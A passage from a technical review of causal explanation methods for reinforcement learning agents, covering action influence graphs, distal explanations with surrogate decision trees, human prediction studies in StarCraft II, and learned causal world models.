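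It is unclear how far people scored above guessing, because the paper describes three options, "which includes 'I don't know'". If that means three actions plus "I don't know", guessing among the actions would earn 5.3 points on average, and even the group without explanations did much better. If "I don't know" was one of the three, guessing between the two actions would earn 8 points on average, and the group without explanations had learned almost nothing from the videos.

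### Satisfaction and trust

The ratings were also higher for the causal explanations, but less consistently. The table shows how much higher the abstract causal group's ratings were on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Difference from no explanation | Difference from relevant-variable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
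| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
| Understandable | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

Three of the four differences are significant in the comparison with relevant-variable explanations, but only one is in the comparison with no explanation. The differences also imply that people who received no explanation gave slightly higher ratings than those who read relevant-variable explanations, which makes the latter a weak baseline.

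*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018), the source of the rating scale, defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports that Chromik and colleagues found users' ratings dropped after a test of their mental model. Madumal and colleagues' participants rated the explanations before the prediction tasks, so nothing had yet exposed the gaps in their understanding. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such ratings only reveal people's opinions, and that researchers often use them to declare success without testing whether an explanation achieves its purpose. Madumal and colleagues did use prediction tasks as well as ratings.

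Madumal and colleagues also expected better understanding to promote trust. Participants rated whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe, and whether they had confidence in it. The groups did not differ significantly, although the causal groups had high averages. The researchers suggest that trust needs more interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second possibility makes trust an awkward measure of success, because a good explanation of a poor player ought to reduce people's trust in that player.

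### Why better predictions don't establish faithfulness

The study gives reasonable evidence that one version of the explanations helped people predict one agent in one game. It is less certain that the causal content was responsible, because the detailed version contained at least as much of it and did not significantly beat either baseline. However, the detailed group's average was much closer to the abstract group's than to the baselines, and the difference between the two causal groups was far from significant (p = 0.735). The detailed explanations may well have helped too, in a study too small to show it. Alternatively, people may have benefited mainly from a short, clear presentation and been helped less by the detailed version because its extra steps made it longer and harder to follow.

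The pictures make this result harder to interpret. Someone who asked a few questions would have seen much of the action influence graph, which is close to a one-page guide to the game. The group without explanations had no such guide, and the relevant-variable group saw a less detailed picture. Testing a group that saw only the graph or only the text would have shown which of them mattered. If the individual answers helped people learn, one might expect those who asked more questions to score higher. In the abstract causal group, they did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33), but with only 30 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the 90-person follow-up in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, causal explanations significantly improved predictions over no explanation in only one of three scenarios.

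Gyevnar and Towers cite this study as an example of next-action prediction, a test they consider easy to carry out, though the next action is sometimes easy to guess. They add that a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. Shymanski et al. report a broader objection from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither people's ratings nor their performance on mental-model tests predicts well how much explanations help a person and an AI system work together.

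Even a large, well-replicated gain in prediction would not show that the explanations were faithful. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, treat satisfaction ratings, measures of faithfulness and tests of prediction as separate approaches, each based on a different idea of understanding. Suppose one agent in this study builds a supply depot when its army is close to the unit limit, and another builds one whenever it has ten workers. Both agents play the same game, so they have the same graph, and "why did you build a supply depot?" is answered with the same causal chain. For the second agent, this chain doesn't describe what triggered the choice. People who read it would still learn that depots are useful and might predict both agents better than before.

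A direct check would change the agent's situation instead of asking people about it. If the agent didn't build a barracks because it had one depot instead of three, then giving it three depots and changing nothing else should make it build one. Madumal and colleagues report no such experiment. Gyevnar and Towers propose a version in which people identify which change to the state would make the agent choose differently. They warn that this task isn't well suited to counterfactual explanations, because the explanation may already contain the answer.

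Rachum and colleagues propose to measure whether explanations help an AI coding agent repair a broken reinforcement learning agent, but they have published only the design so far. In one planned test, the broken agent is trained with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it settles for small treasures nearby because it undervalues large ones further away. An action influence graph would probably help little here. The discount factor is part of the agent, not the environment, so the graph would be the same for the broken agent and a healthy one, and its explanation, that moving towards the small treasure leads to a reward, would be correct.

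## Distal explanations: adding the agent's policy and the actions it makes possible

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and his co-authors write that their original method shows why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it, because its structural equations model the environment. Their follow-up method keeps the action influence graph but replaces the equations with a small decision tree that copies the agent's choices. Its explanations also include a later action that the current one makes possible.

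An earlier version of the paper, *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020), gave a more practical reason for the tree. Its only objection to the equations was that they predicted the agent's actions poorly.

### Two agents with the same causal chain

The two agents that built supply depots for different reasons got the same explanation because they shared a graph. This also happens when agents train soldiers. Suppose a hasty agent attacks once it has more than 12 soldiers, while a patient one waits until it has more than 18. With ten soldiers each, both train another, and the explanation from the causal chain is the same for both.

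But if someone gave each agent three more soldiers, the hasty one would attack and the patient one would keep training. Neither 12 nor 18 appears in the structural equations, because these numbers are part of the policies.

An explanation of the environment may be enough for someone who wants to learn the game, but anyone who has to work with one of these agents, or repair it, needs to know about its policy.

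### How people explained the agent

The idea of adding a later action came from a study of how people themselves explain agents. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents. Ten saw no explanations, ten read Khan, Poupart and Black's relevant-variable explanations, and ten read causal explanations. In each of eight rounds, participants watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation in a text box. This produced 240 explanations, whose concepts the researchers labelled by hand.

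Participants most often mentioned actions and state variables, followed by time, which mainly meant the agent's future actions. One participant wrote that the AI "will want to have barracks so that it can then train soldiers". People who had not read causal explanations also used causal language in their own explanations.

Madumal and colleagues connect the references to the future with opportunity chains, one of five types of causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton and his colleagues distinguish. In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In the participant's explanation, having barracks enables the agent to train soldiers, and training produces an army. Madumal and colleagues define a distal action as the action that depends most on the agent taking its current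 one, so they use "distal" for the future, whereas psychologists use it for a remote cause in the past.

The study's design probably increased the number of references to the future. Participants wrote each explanation on the page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so many may have been justifying that prediction. One published example, "It will keep attacking while it has the advantage", reads like a prediction with a reason attached. People who ask an agent "why did you do that?" may want a different kind of explanation. The researchers also report no measure of how consistently different people would label the explanations.

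### A decision tree that copies the agent

The program again samples stored steps from the agent's training, this time to fit a decision tree that predicts the agent's action from the state. The tree is a surrogate policy, a simple model trained to make the same choices as the agent.

A large tree would produce long explanations, so Madumal and colleagues allow it only as many leaves as the agent has actions. The StarCraft agent has four actions, and its tree amounts to four rules:

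| Agent's own units | Barracks | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train a soldier |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

These rules use only two of the nine state variables, and the number of supply depots isn't one of the two. An explanation based on the tree therefore can't give a shortage of depots as the reason for building a new one, which was the reason in the original method's published answer.

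Madumal and colleagues write that the leaves of such a tree will be the agent's set of actions, but the limit doesn't guarantee this. Two leaves can carry the same action, so some other action has no leaf, and the program has no path from which to explain it. Even with one leaf per action, the tree can hold only one set of conditions for each. If an agent builds depots early in the match and again whenever its army nears the unit limit, the tree omits one of the two reasons.

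### Filtering the tree's reasons through the graph

Suppose the agent has four units and three barracks, and builds a supply depot. The path through the tree gives two conditions for this choice: no more than five units and more than two barracks. Madumal and colleagues filter the path because it can contain variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. Their program keeps only the conditions whose variables lie on the causal chain for building a depot, which runs from depots to units to damage.

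The number of units passes the filter and the number of barracks doesn't. The answer to "why did you build a supply depot?" is therefore that the agent has four units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. (The running text of the paper names barracks as the variable that remains, but its example sentence keeps the units, which fits the graph. The example also gives the agent one barracks, and with that number the tree would have built another barracks.)

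This filter works against the purpose of the tree. Having few units explains why the agent didn't train or attack, but in the tree only the number of barracks explains why it built a depot instead of a barracks, and the filter deletes that number.

The filter keeps a variable only if it lies between the action and the reward, which depends on the environment, and affects the agent's choice, which depends on the policy. The agent described earlier builds a depot whenever it has ten workers, and a tree could capture this habit by splitting on the number of workers. But workers come before depots in the graph, so they aren't on the chain from depots to the reward. The filter would remove the agent's actual reason and leave only its goal. A reason that makes no causal sense may be the most useful one for someone looking for faults.

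### Answering "why not build barracks?"

For a why-not question, the program looks for a small change to the state that would have changed the tree's choice. The agent from the last example has three barracks and builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the conditions on the path to "build supply depot", which are five units or fewer and more than two barracks.
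2. It starts with the condition nearest the leaf and moves its threshold by a small step of 0.01, from 2 to 1.99. It then puts this value into the state as the number of barracks.
3. It runs the changed state through the tree, which now chooses "build barracks".
4. It compares the variables on the new path with the causal chain for building a barracks, which runs from barracks to units and on to the damage. Barracks are on both.
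5. It contrasts the actual value, 3, with the counterfactual value, 1.99, and adds the reward variables.

A count of 1.99 barracks is impossible, so in words the answer is that the agent would have built a barracks if it had had two or fewer. This is a clear improvement on the original method, whose counterfactual of three supply depots had no clear source, because the value comes from a model of the agent's choices and the answer is about the alternative in the question.

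The definitions are still incomplete. The number of units is also on both the path and the chain, so the definition would keep it, but the worked example drops it. Presumably the program should leave it out because its value hasn't changed. The published algorithm also doesn't take the alternative action as an input. It moves the thresholds on the current path one at a time and uses whatever action results. If someone asks this agent "why didn't you attack?", neither change leads to attacking. Raising the number of units just above five leads to training, and attacking requires more than 18 units, a threshold on a different branch.

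Madumal and colleagues print the final sentence for another case, in which the agent has ten units and trains a marine (the game's basic soldier). Someone again asks why it didn't build a barracks. The computed contrast is between the actual ten units and a counterfactual five, and the predicted distal action is an attack. The two methods answer as follows, in slightly tidied wording:

- **Original method:** It is more desirable to train a marine to have more units, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.
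- **Distal explanation:** Because the number of units is less than the optimal number 18, it is more desirable to train a marine to enable an attack, as the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

From the second answer, the listener learns when the agent will stop training, which would distinguish the hasty agent from the patient one. But "optimal" is too strong, since 18 is only the point at which the tree switches from training to attacking. The number also belongs to a different question, why the agent trained instead of attacking. The contrast with building a barracks is at five units, which the program computed but the answer leaves out.

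### Predicting the action that comes later

A small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of what came before, predicts the distal action. The network has a hidden layer of ten units. Madumal and colleagues train it on recorded sequences of states and actions that end with the last action in a causal chain, which in StarCraft is the attack. The correct output for each sequence is the next action in the recording that belongs to the chain. The network also predicts the expected total reward, but the explanation doesn't use this prediction.

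The program mentions the predicted action only if that action labels an arrow on the causal chain of the current action. When the agent builds a supply depot, the explanation can mention training or attacking, because both label arrows on the chain from depots to the damage. The original explanations relied on these later actions without naming them.

The network learns which action tends to come next, even if the current action isn't what makes it possible. In StarCraft II, an agent can't train marines before it has a barracks, so building one enables training. But an agent with ten marines can already attack. If it trains an eleventh first, that is only because its policy is to wait for a larger army. The two cases look alike in a recording because one action follows the other in both. Telling them apart would require preventing the first action and seeing whether the second becomes impossible.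 Madumal and colleagues call the network's prediction an approximation and don't report how often it was right.

### How well the tree predicts the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested the tree on the six environments from the original paper. The table shows the percentage of actions predicted correctly over 100 episodes by the best of the three kinds of structural equation, the small tree, and a tree with no size limit.

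| Environment | Best structural equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the equations in every environment. This isn't surprising, since the program fits the tree to those actions, while the equations predict state variables and need an extra rule to turn their predictions into an action. In LunarLander the gain was under one percentage point, and more than a quarter of the tree's predictions were still wrong.

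In Cartpole, the agent has two actions, so the small tree has two leaves and a single threshold on one variable. That threshold reproduces about 97% of the agent's pushes. Because the tree tests only one variable, every explanation of a push would cite that variable.

The unlimited tree did much worse than the small one in StarCraft II. One possible reason is that the program collects examples throughout the agent's training, including before the agent could play well, whereas the test uses the trained agent. A tree without a size limit can memorise those early choices and so partly reproduce policies the agent no longer follows.

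*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a decision tree as the surrogate, but trains it in several rounds with an algorithm called DAgger (Ross and colleagues, 2011). DAgger adds training examples from states the tree reaches when it acts, paired with the agent's choices in those states. This keeps small copying errors from building up as the tree drifts into situations the agent never visited. It might also help with why-not questions, since a counterfactual state can lie outside the states the agent usually visits.

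### The study with 90 people

The second study with people used three scenarios built on StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent plays the usual game of building a base and destroying the enemy's.
- In the rescue scenario, the agent has to find a missing unit and fly it back to the base while avoiding or destroying enemies.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. They put up a series of structures that leads to an elite unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

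Madumal and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 90 after excluding 16 for poor-quality responses. Every participant completed all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations from the original method and one with distal explanations. Each combination of scenario and explanation therefore had 30 participants, who each answered four questions. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative one, they answered "What would you do next?" and had to pick the action that best supported the agent. They could choose among three actions and "I don't know".

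| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% correct | 53% correct | 60% correct |
| Rescue | 62% correct | 71% correct | 80% correct |
| Collaborative | 46% correct | 50% correct | 81% correct |

(For causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, the paper also prints 50%, but the reported test result fits 53%.)

Distal explanations did significantly better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001). The differences of seven points in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.297) and nine points in the rescue scenario (p = 0.095) could be due to chance.

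Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and only on one of two tests. A test on the proportions of correct answers gave p = 0.019, but it treats the 120 answers in each group as independent. Each person gave four of those answers, and someone who misunderstood the agent would probably get several wrong. A t-test gave p = 0.056. The improvement of 15 percentage points is about as large as the one Madumal and colleagues found in their original study with 120 people, so the effect may be real and the groups too small to confirm it.

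The large gain in the collaborative scenario is the main evidence for distal explanations, but it has more than one possible cause. The explanation names a later action that the agent's current one leads to, and the participant's task was to choose an action that fits the agent's plan. Being told part of the plan would help with this even if the participant understood nothing else about the agent. Distal explanations also add two things to causal ones: the tree's thresholds and the later action. Testing a group that received only one of these additions would have shown which helped. Madumal and colleagues say the result needs further investigation.

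The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% of the ratings for distal explanations were the top score of 5, compared with about 20% for causal explanations, and the difference was significant for all four qualities. In the adversarial scenario, only the difference in sufficient detail was significant (56% against 40%, p = 0.014). In the rescue scenario, people rated both kinds of explanation nearly the same, although they made a higher share of correct predictions with distal explanations.

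### Does copying the agent's choices make an explanation faithful?

Madumal and colleagues write that task prediction measures how faithful the surrogate policy is to the agent's policy. "Faithful" is commonly used this way. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines a surrogate's fidelity as the percentage of states in which it picks the same action as the original policy, and *ReShap* (2026) reports this agreement for decision trees and two kinds of regression.

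A surrogate can agree closely with an agent for trivial reasons. In *ReShap*, one result is missing for agents trained with the A2C algorithm on two Atari games, because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A surrogate that always predicted the same action would match such an agent perfectly without explaining its decisions.

A tree can predict an agent's actions well for the wrong reasons, even when the agent's behaviour is varied. Suppose an agent attacks once it has 20 workers, and in ordinary matches its army passes 18 units at about the same time. A tree that splits on army size will then predict nearly every attack. But if someone destroys half the army just after the agent gets its twentieth worker, the tree will predict training, while the agent will still attack. Recordings of ordinary matches contain few such moments, so the agreement score barely reflects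 them, but a why-not question is about this kind of change.

The tree is also limited by the variables it is given. Saulières describes a method in which the tree uses the positions of the figures on the screen instead of the image itself. This makes its rules readable, but if the agent reacts to something else in the image, the rules can't include it. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, argue that a truthful explanation has to take the decision-maker's computational process into account. A tree fitted to recorded choices contains no direct information about this process.

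Tests with people don't establish whether a surrogate matches the agent if they concern only the surrogate. In the study with SILVER, participants saw a decision tree and game states from MsPacman and had to work out which action the tree would choose, which tests whether people can read the tree. The researchers selected the tree partly because it outperformed the policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Better play is welcome if the tree will replace the agent, but it also means that the tree isn't an exact copy of the policy.

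The surrogate still has an advantage over the structural equations, because its answers are claims about the agent that someone can check. Here too, a direct and easy test is to change the agent's situation, for example by reducing the number of barracks from three to two, and run the agent's own policy on the result. Madumal and colleagues again report no such test. It would not prove that the whole explanation is right, and the agent may behave oddly in states unlike any it has met, but it would catch counterfactuals that are true only of the tree. This problem disappears if the agent's policy is itself a decision tree because, as Madumal and colleagues note, the program can then skip the surrogate and report the path the agent followed.

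People still have to supply the action influence graph. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs by hand for the three scenarios and the five benchmarks. The tree and the network need only recordings of the agent, so a mistake in the graph no longer distorts any equation, but it can still remove a correct reason from an explanation. For example, if someone forgot the arrow from supply depots to units, the filter would delete army size from every explanation of a new depot. The researchers proposed learning the graph while the agent trains as their next step.

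## Learning the graph from data: the causal world model of Yu, Ruan and Xing

Madumal and colleagues left learning the graph as future work, and Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) later proposed a method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. People still choose the variables, but a program uses recorded play to work out which variables affect each other and in which direction. Neural networks then determine which arrows in the graph matter under each action, and the method simulates the agent's next few steps to extend the causal chain to the reward.

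Saulières lists two earlier methods that learn a causal graph with few arrows, one by Volodin (2021) and one by Herlau and Larsen (2022). Yu and colleagues object that Volodin's graph helps people understand the environment but not what the agent does.

### One graph for all actions

Yu and colleagues introduce their approach with the vacuum world, a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner moves between two squares. The state variables are the cleaner's position and whether each square is clean. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. The model also has an outcome variable, which is a result of the step but isn't part of the state. It indicates whether the move failed because the cleaner hit the edge of the world.

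A model of the vacuum world can use a single graph in which the action is one of the causes, or a separate graph for each action, as in an action influence model. The table shows what each variable depends on under the world's rules.

| After the step | Single graph | Left | Right | Suck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, action | Nothing (always square 1) | Nothing (always square 2) | Position |
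| Square 1 clean | Square 1, position, action | Square 1 | Square 1 | Square 1, position |
| Square 2 clean | Square 2, position, action | Square 2 | Square 2 | Square 2, position |
| Move failed | Position, action | Position | Position | Nothing |

The separate graphs are more useful for explaining an action. The single graph has an arrow from the cleaner's position to the cleanliness of square 1, but it doesn't show that position matters only when the cleaner takes the suck action.

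Learning a separate graph for each action directly would require splitting the recorded steps by action. Rare actions would then have very little data, and the split is impossible if an action can take infinitely many values, as a throttle setting can. Yu and colleagues therefore learn the single graph from all the data and derive the action-specific graphs from it.

Their graph also treats a variable's values before and after a step as two separate variables, so the current number of supply depots can be a cause of the next number. Madumal and colleagues' graph couldn't represent this, so their equation for depots had to estimate the total from the number of workers.

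### Which arrows to keep

The model's inputs, u, are the current state variables and the action. Its outputs, v, are the next state variables and the outcome variables. Arrows run only from inputs to outputs, which assumes that the outputs are independent of each other once all inputs are fixed.

For each pair of an input and an output, the program applies the following rule:

u_i ∈ PA(v_j) ⇔ not (u_i ⊥ v_j | u_−i)

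Here u_i is one input, v_j is one output, and PA(v_j) is the set of v_j's parents, meaning its direct causes. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", the vertical bar means "given", and u_−i means all inputs except u_i. The program draws an arrow from an input to an output if the input helps to predict the output when all other inputs are known. It checks this with a conditional independence test.

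Suppose the vacuum cleaner always cleans square 1 before square 2. Whenever square 2 is clean, square 1 will also be clean at the next step, so the two are correlated. But once the program has accounted for square 1's current condition and the cleaner's position and action, the condition of square 2 does not help predict whether square 1 will be clean next. The program therefore draws no arrow from square 2 to square 1.

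An agent's training data is full of correlations of this kind. The agent chooses its actions based on the state, so actions correlate with state variables, and state variables also correlate with each other through their shared history. Holding all other inputs fixed removes these correlations, but the program can hold fixed only the variables that someone has included.

Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the true graph whichever policy produced the data, provided that every real dependence shows up in that data. An agent that never tries some action can easily violate this assumption. Statisticians call the assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations.

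With limited data, the program also needs a threshold, η, for deciding when a dependence is strong enough to count. A smaller η keeps fewer arrows, which makes the graph easier to read and the predictions less accurate. (One sentence in the paper has this the other way round, but the theorem supports this direction.)

### Which arrows matter under an action

The program next fits one neural network per output, which receives only that output's parents. Each network assigns a weight to every parent that is a state variable:

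α_ij = exp(k_i · q_j) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q_j))

- α_ij is the weight of state variable i in the prediction of output j.
- k_i is the key of state variable i, a list of learned numbers that all the networks share.
- q_j is the query, a list of numbers that the network for output j computes from the action.
- The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so a better match gives a higher score.
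- The sum runs over all state variables m that are parents of output j.
- The 1 in the denominator represents the action, whose own weight is 1 divided by the same denominator. All the weights therefore add up to 1.

The keys are fixed after training, so the weights depend only on the action. To get the graph for an action, the program keeps the arrows whose weight exceeds a second threshold, τ.

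Here is an example with invented numbers for the cleanliness of square 1, using τ = 0.1:

| Action | Score of square 1 | Score of position | Weight of square 1 | Weight of position | Weight of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Suck | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The program drops the arrow from position when the action is Left and keeps it when the action is Suck, as the rules of the vacuum world require. The same calculation works for a throttle, because the network can compute a query for any throttle setting.

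The formula has two weaknesses as a way of choosing causes. Because the weights ignore the state, an arrow is either active or inactive for all uses of an action. In StarCraft II, the number of supply depots limits training only when the army is close to the unit limit, but the arrow in the graph for training is the same in every state. The weight is also only part of a variable's influence, because the network multiplies it by a second list of numbers computed from the variable's value. A variable with a small weight and large numbers can therefore matter more than the threshold suggests.

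### Simulating the way to the reward

To explain an action, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from the current state and uses the model to predict the result of the action in question.
2. It lets the agent's own policy choose the next action, predicts the result, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If a recording of what really happened is available, it can use that instead.
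3. It draws the variables of all these steps in one large graph, with the arrows that are active under each step's action. In the first step, it leaves out arrows into variables that the explained action can't affect.
4. It searches for all paths from the current state to the rewards the asker is interested in. These paths form the causal chain.

The distal method predicted one later action with a separate network, whereas here the later actions come from the policy. This helps distinguish the hasty agent described earlier, which attacks once it has more than 12 soldiers, from the patient one, which attacks once it has more than 18. If each starts with ten soldiers and trains one per step, then in a four-step simulation the hasty agent attacks in the fourth step while the patient one is still training. The two chains therefore differ, but neither includes the threshold that explains why.

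To answer a why-not question, the program replaces the action with the alternative, simulates the same number of steps and reports the variables that appear in only one of the chains or have different values. This comparison is fairer than the one in the barracks example because both sides extend equally far into the future. If the program compares a recording of what happened with a simulation of the alternative, some of the differences may be due to errors in the model. Simulating both sides would avoid this. Yu and colleagues define the contrastive answer but give no example of one.

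### Landing a spacecraft and building marines

The first demonstration uses a version of LunarLander in which the agent sets the throttles of a main and a side engine. The state has seven variables: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity and leg contact. Three outcome variables record fuel cost, crashing and coming to rest. Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 steps from a trained agent and learned the graph from them. For readability, they show a four-step chain for only two of the rewards. The throttles change the three velocities, which then change the angle and the distance to the landing site, for which the agent gets rewards.

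The program found no causes for coming to rest. Yu and colleagues plausibly explain that the policy produced too few opportunities to find them, but they also conclude that resting isn't an important consideration for the agent. That doesn't follow from the missing arrows, which show only that the test found no effect. The environment rewards coming to rest, and an agent could aim for it in every flight while producing only a few such moments in the data.

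The second demonstration, Build-Marine, comes from a StarCraft II minigame in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns 1 point for each. The state consists of the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available and the game time. At each step, the agent decides which of these four to build, if any. In this case, the agent and the model learned together.

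For the action "build supply depots", the complete explanation lists these changes:

- at once, depots rise from 7 to 11 and money falls from 505 to 330
- after two steps, barracks rise from 1 to 3 and money rises to 465
- after three steps, barracks rise from 3 to 6 and money falls to 430
- after four steps, marines rise from 0 to 6, which earns a reward of 6

The short version includes only the six marines and the reward, following Madumal and colleagues' rule for minimally complete explanations. Yu and colleagues point out that the chain reflects real rules of the game, including that barracks require at least one depot and that everything costs money. Including money also improves on Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft graph, which had no variable for minerals.

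But the explanation is less convincing for this decision. Yu and colleagues write that the agent builds depots to gain permission to build barracks and to have enough supplies for marines. With seven depots and one barracks, it already had that permission. It may have needed the supplies, but the chain shows only that depots can affect marines, not that these four depots were necessary for these six marines. Simulating the same steps without the new depots would be a simple check.

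### The missing arrow from workers to money

In StarCraft II, workers collect minerals, so more workers mean more income. But the learned graph for Build-Marine has no arrow from the number of workers to the next amount of money. Yu and colleagues say the arrow is missing because the agent didn't explore building more workers enough during training to reveal the effect.

Suppose each worker brings in 10 minerals per step. If the agent has 12 workers in nearly all the recorded steps, its income is nearly always 120. A prediction of money that ignores the number of workers is then almost as good as one that includes it, so the test finds no dependence. If the agent had 12 workers in half the steps and 20 in the other half, its income would be 120 or 200, and the test would easily detect the dependence. Adding more recordings in which the agent nearly always has 12 workers would help little.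 The program needs recordings in which the number of workers varies for reasons unrelated to the other inputs.

The missing arrow distorts the answer to "why did you build a worker?" No path leads from the extra worker to the extra income. The worker's price still reduces the agent's money, and money affects the number of marines, so the only path to the reward goes through the cost. The explanation would therefore give having less money for marines as the reason for the purchase.

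To answer "why didn't you build a worker?", the program simulates buying one. A worker costs 50 minerals, as much as a marine, and in the simulation it never earns anything back. The answer would be that building a worker leads to fewer marines. This is bad advice over a 15-minute match, but someone who doesn't know the game would have no reason to doubt it.

Adding the arrow might not be enough to correct the answer. At 10 minerals per step, a worker takes five steps to earn back its cost, so a four-step simulation would still show a loss. Whether an investment looks sensible can therefore depend on how many steps a person chooses to simulate.

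In Build-Marine the gap could also maintain itself, because the agent practises partly in simulations produced by the model. In these simulations workers cost money and earn nothing, so the agent learns to avoid them, and its real matches then contain few examples that could correct the graph. Making the agent build workers at random in some matches would break this cycle. (The agent does keep collecting real data, so it might also discover the effect by accident.)

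The missing arrow was useful to a developer because it exposed a weakness in the agent's exploration. But Yu and colleagues recognised it as an error only because they knew what workers do, so an expert still has to check a graph that is learned from data.

### How accurately the method recovers a known graph

Nobody has a complete list of the true arrows in StarCraft II to compare a learned graph with, so Yu and colleagues built a small artificial environment with four actions and five state variables, whose equations they wrote themselves. One variable, for example, increases by the value of a second variable under one action, by the value of a third under another, and by 5 or 10 under the other two. Another variable is a clock, which is strongly correlated with one of the other variables because both rise steadily, although neither affects the other.

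| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned single graph, then attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention weights alone, with every input allowed | 90.0% |

Five current variables, five next variables and four actions allow 100 arrows, of which 26 exist according to the equations. These accuracy percentages probably count all possible arrows. If so, a program that drew none would score 74%. Attention alone would then make ten mistakes, separate discovery three and the full method fewer than one on average. The full method's advantage over separate discovery would therefore be about two arrows in one small environment, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs.

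Attention alone also fails in Build-Marine, which strengthens the case against it. Without the learned graph, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots when the agent builds depots. The resulting explanation was that there would be four depots because the game time was 140. The agent always builds more depots as a match goes on, so time predicts their number well without causing it. In the learned graph, game time affects only itself. The same confusion could distort Madumal and colleagues' equation for depots, but the test avoids it here because time is one of the recorded variables.

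### Training the agent with the same model

A model with few arrows uses less information than one in which everything can affect everything, so it might predict too poorly to be useful for learning. Yu and colleagues tested this in Cartpole, two versions of LunarLander and Build-Marine. They trained agents partly on steps simulated by their model and compared them with agents that used one of two dense models or no model.

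The agents that used the sparse model performed about as well as those with dense models in all four environments. They learned faster than agents without a model in Cartpole and in the LunarLander version with discrete actions, and reached higher scores in Build-Marine. In LunarLander with throttles, the final scores were similar to those of agents without a model, but learning was more stable. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final scores. The results support the claim that making the graph readable need not reduce performance much when there are six or seven well-chosen variables.

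Yu and colleagues also argue that explanations become more faithful to the agent's intention when the same model trains the agent and explains its decisions. This argument has some merit, since an agent that learned in simulations where workers earn nothing may well avoid workers for the reason the explanation gives. But the trained policy doesn't search the graph for a path to the reward, so the causal chain describes the consequences of an action rather than the computation that selected it. The argument doesn't apply to agents trained without the model, such as the one in the first LunarLander demonstration.

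### What people still supply

The method learns the graph from data but leaves other expert work to people. They must divide the environment into variables, which Yu and colleagues call the main weakness of their approach. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so the researchers reduced the state to six and used simple rules for details such as where to put a building. People also define the reward terms and the condition that ends an episode, and set the two thresholds and the number of simulated steps. Defining the reward terms by hand has one advantage over the original method, which treated any variable without outgoing arrows as a goal.

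The paper reports no study with people, so there is no evidence that these chains help anyone understand or predict an agent. But Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) did test a related approach with people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They add a "reverse world model", which predicts what the state should have been for the agent to prefer the alternative action, and report that these explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the policy. Madumal and colleagues seemed to be aiming for this kind of explanation in their barracks example, with its three supply depots instead of one.

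Testing for arrows also becomes harder as variables are added, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of variables, and each test takes longer and needs more data. Yu, Ruan and Xing call the rule "hardly scalable" in a follow-up, *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024), where they group objects into classes that share arrows. For example, the program uses a single test to decide whether the position of one type of enemy affects the health of marines, and applies the result to every enemy of that type and every marine. People have to supply the classes. In the 2024 paper, Yu, Ruan and Xing measure the accuracy of graphs and predictions, and mention explanation only as a possible use.

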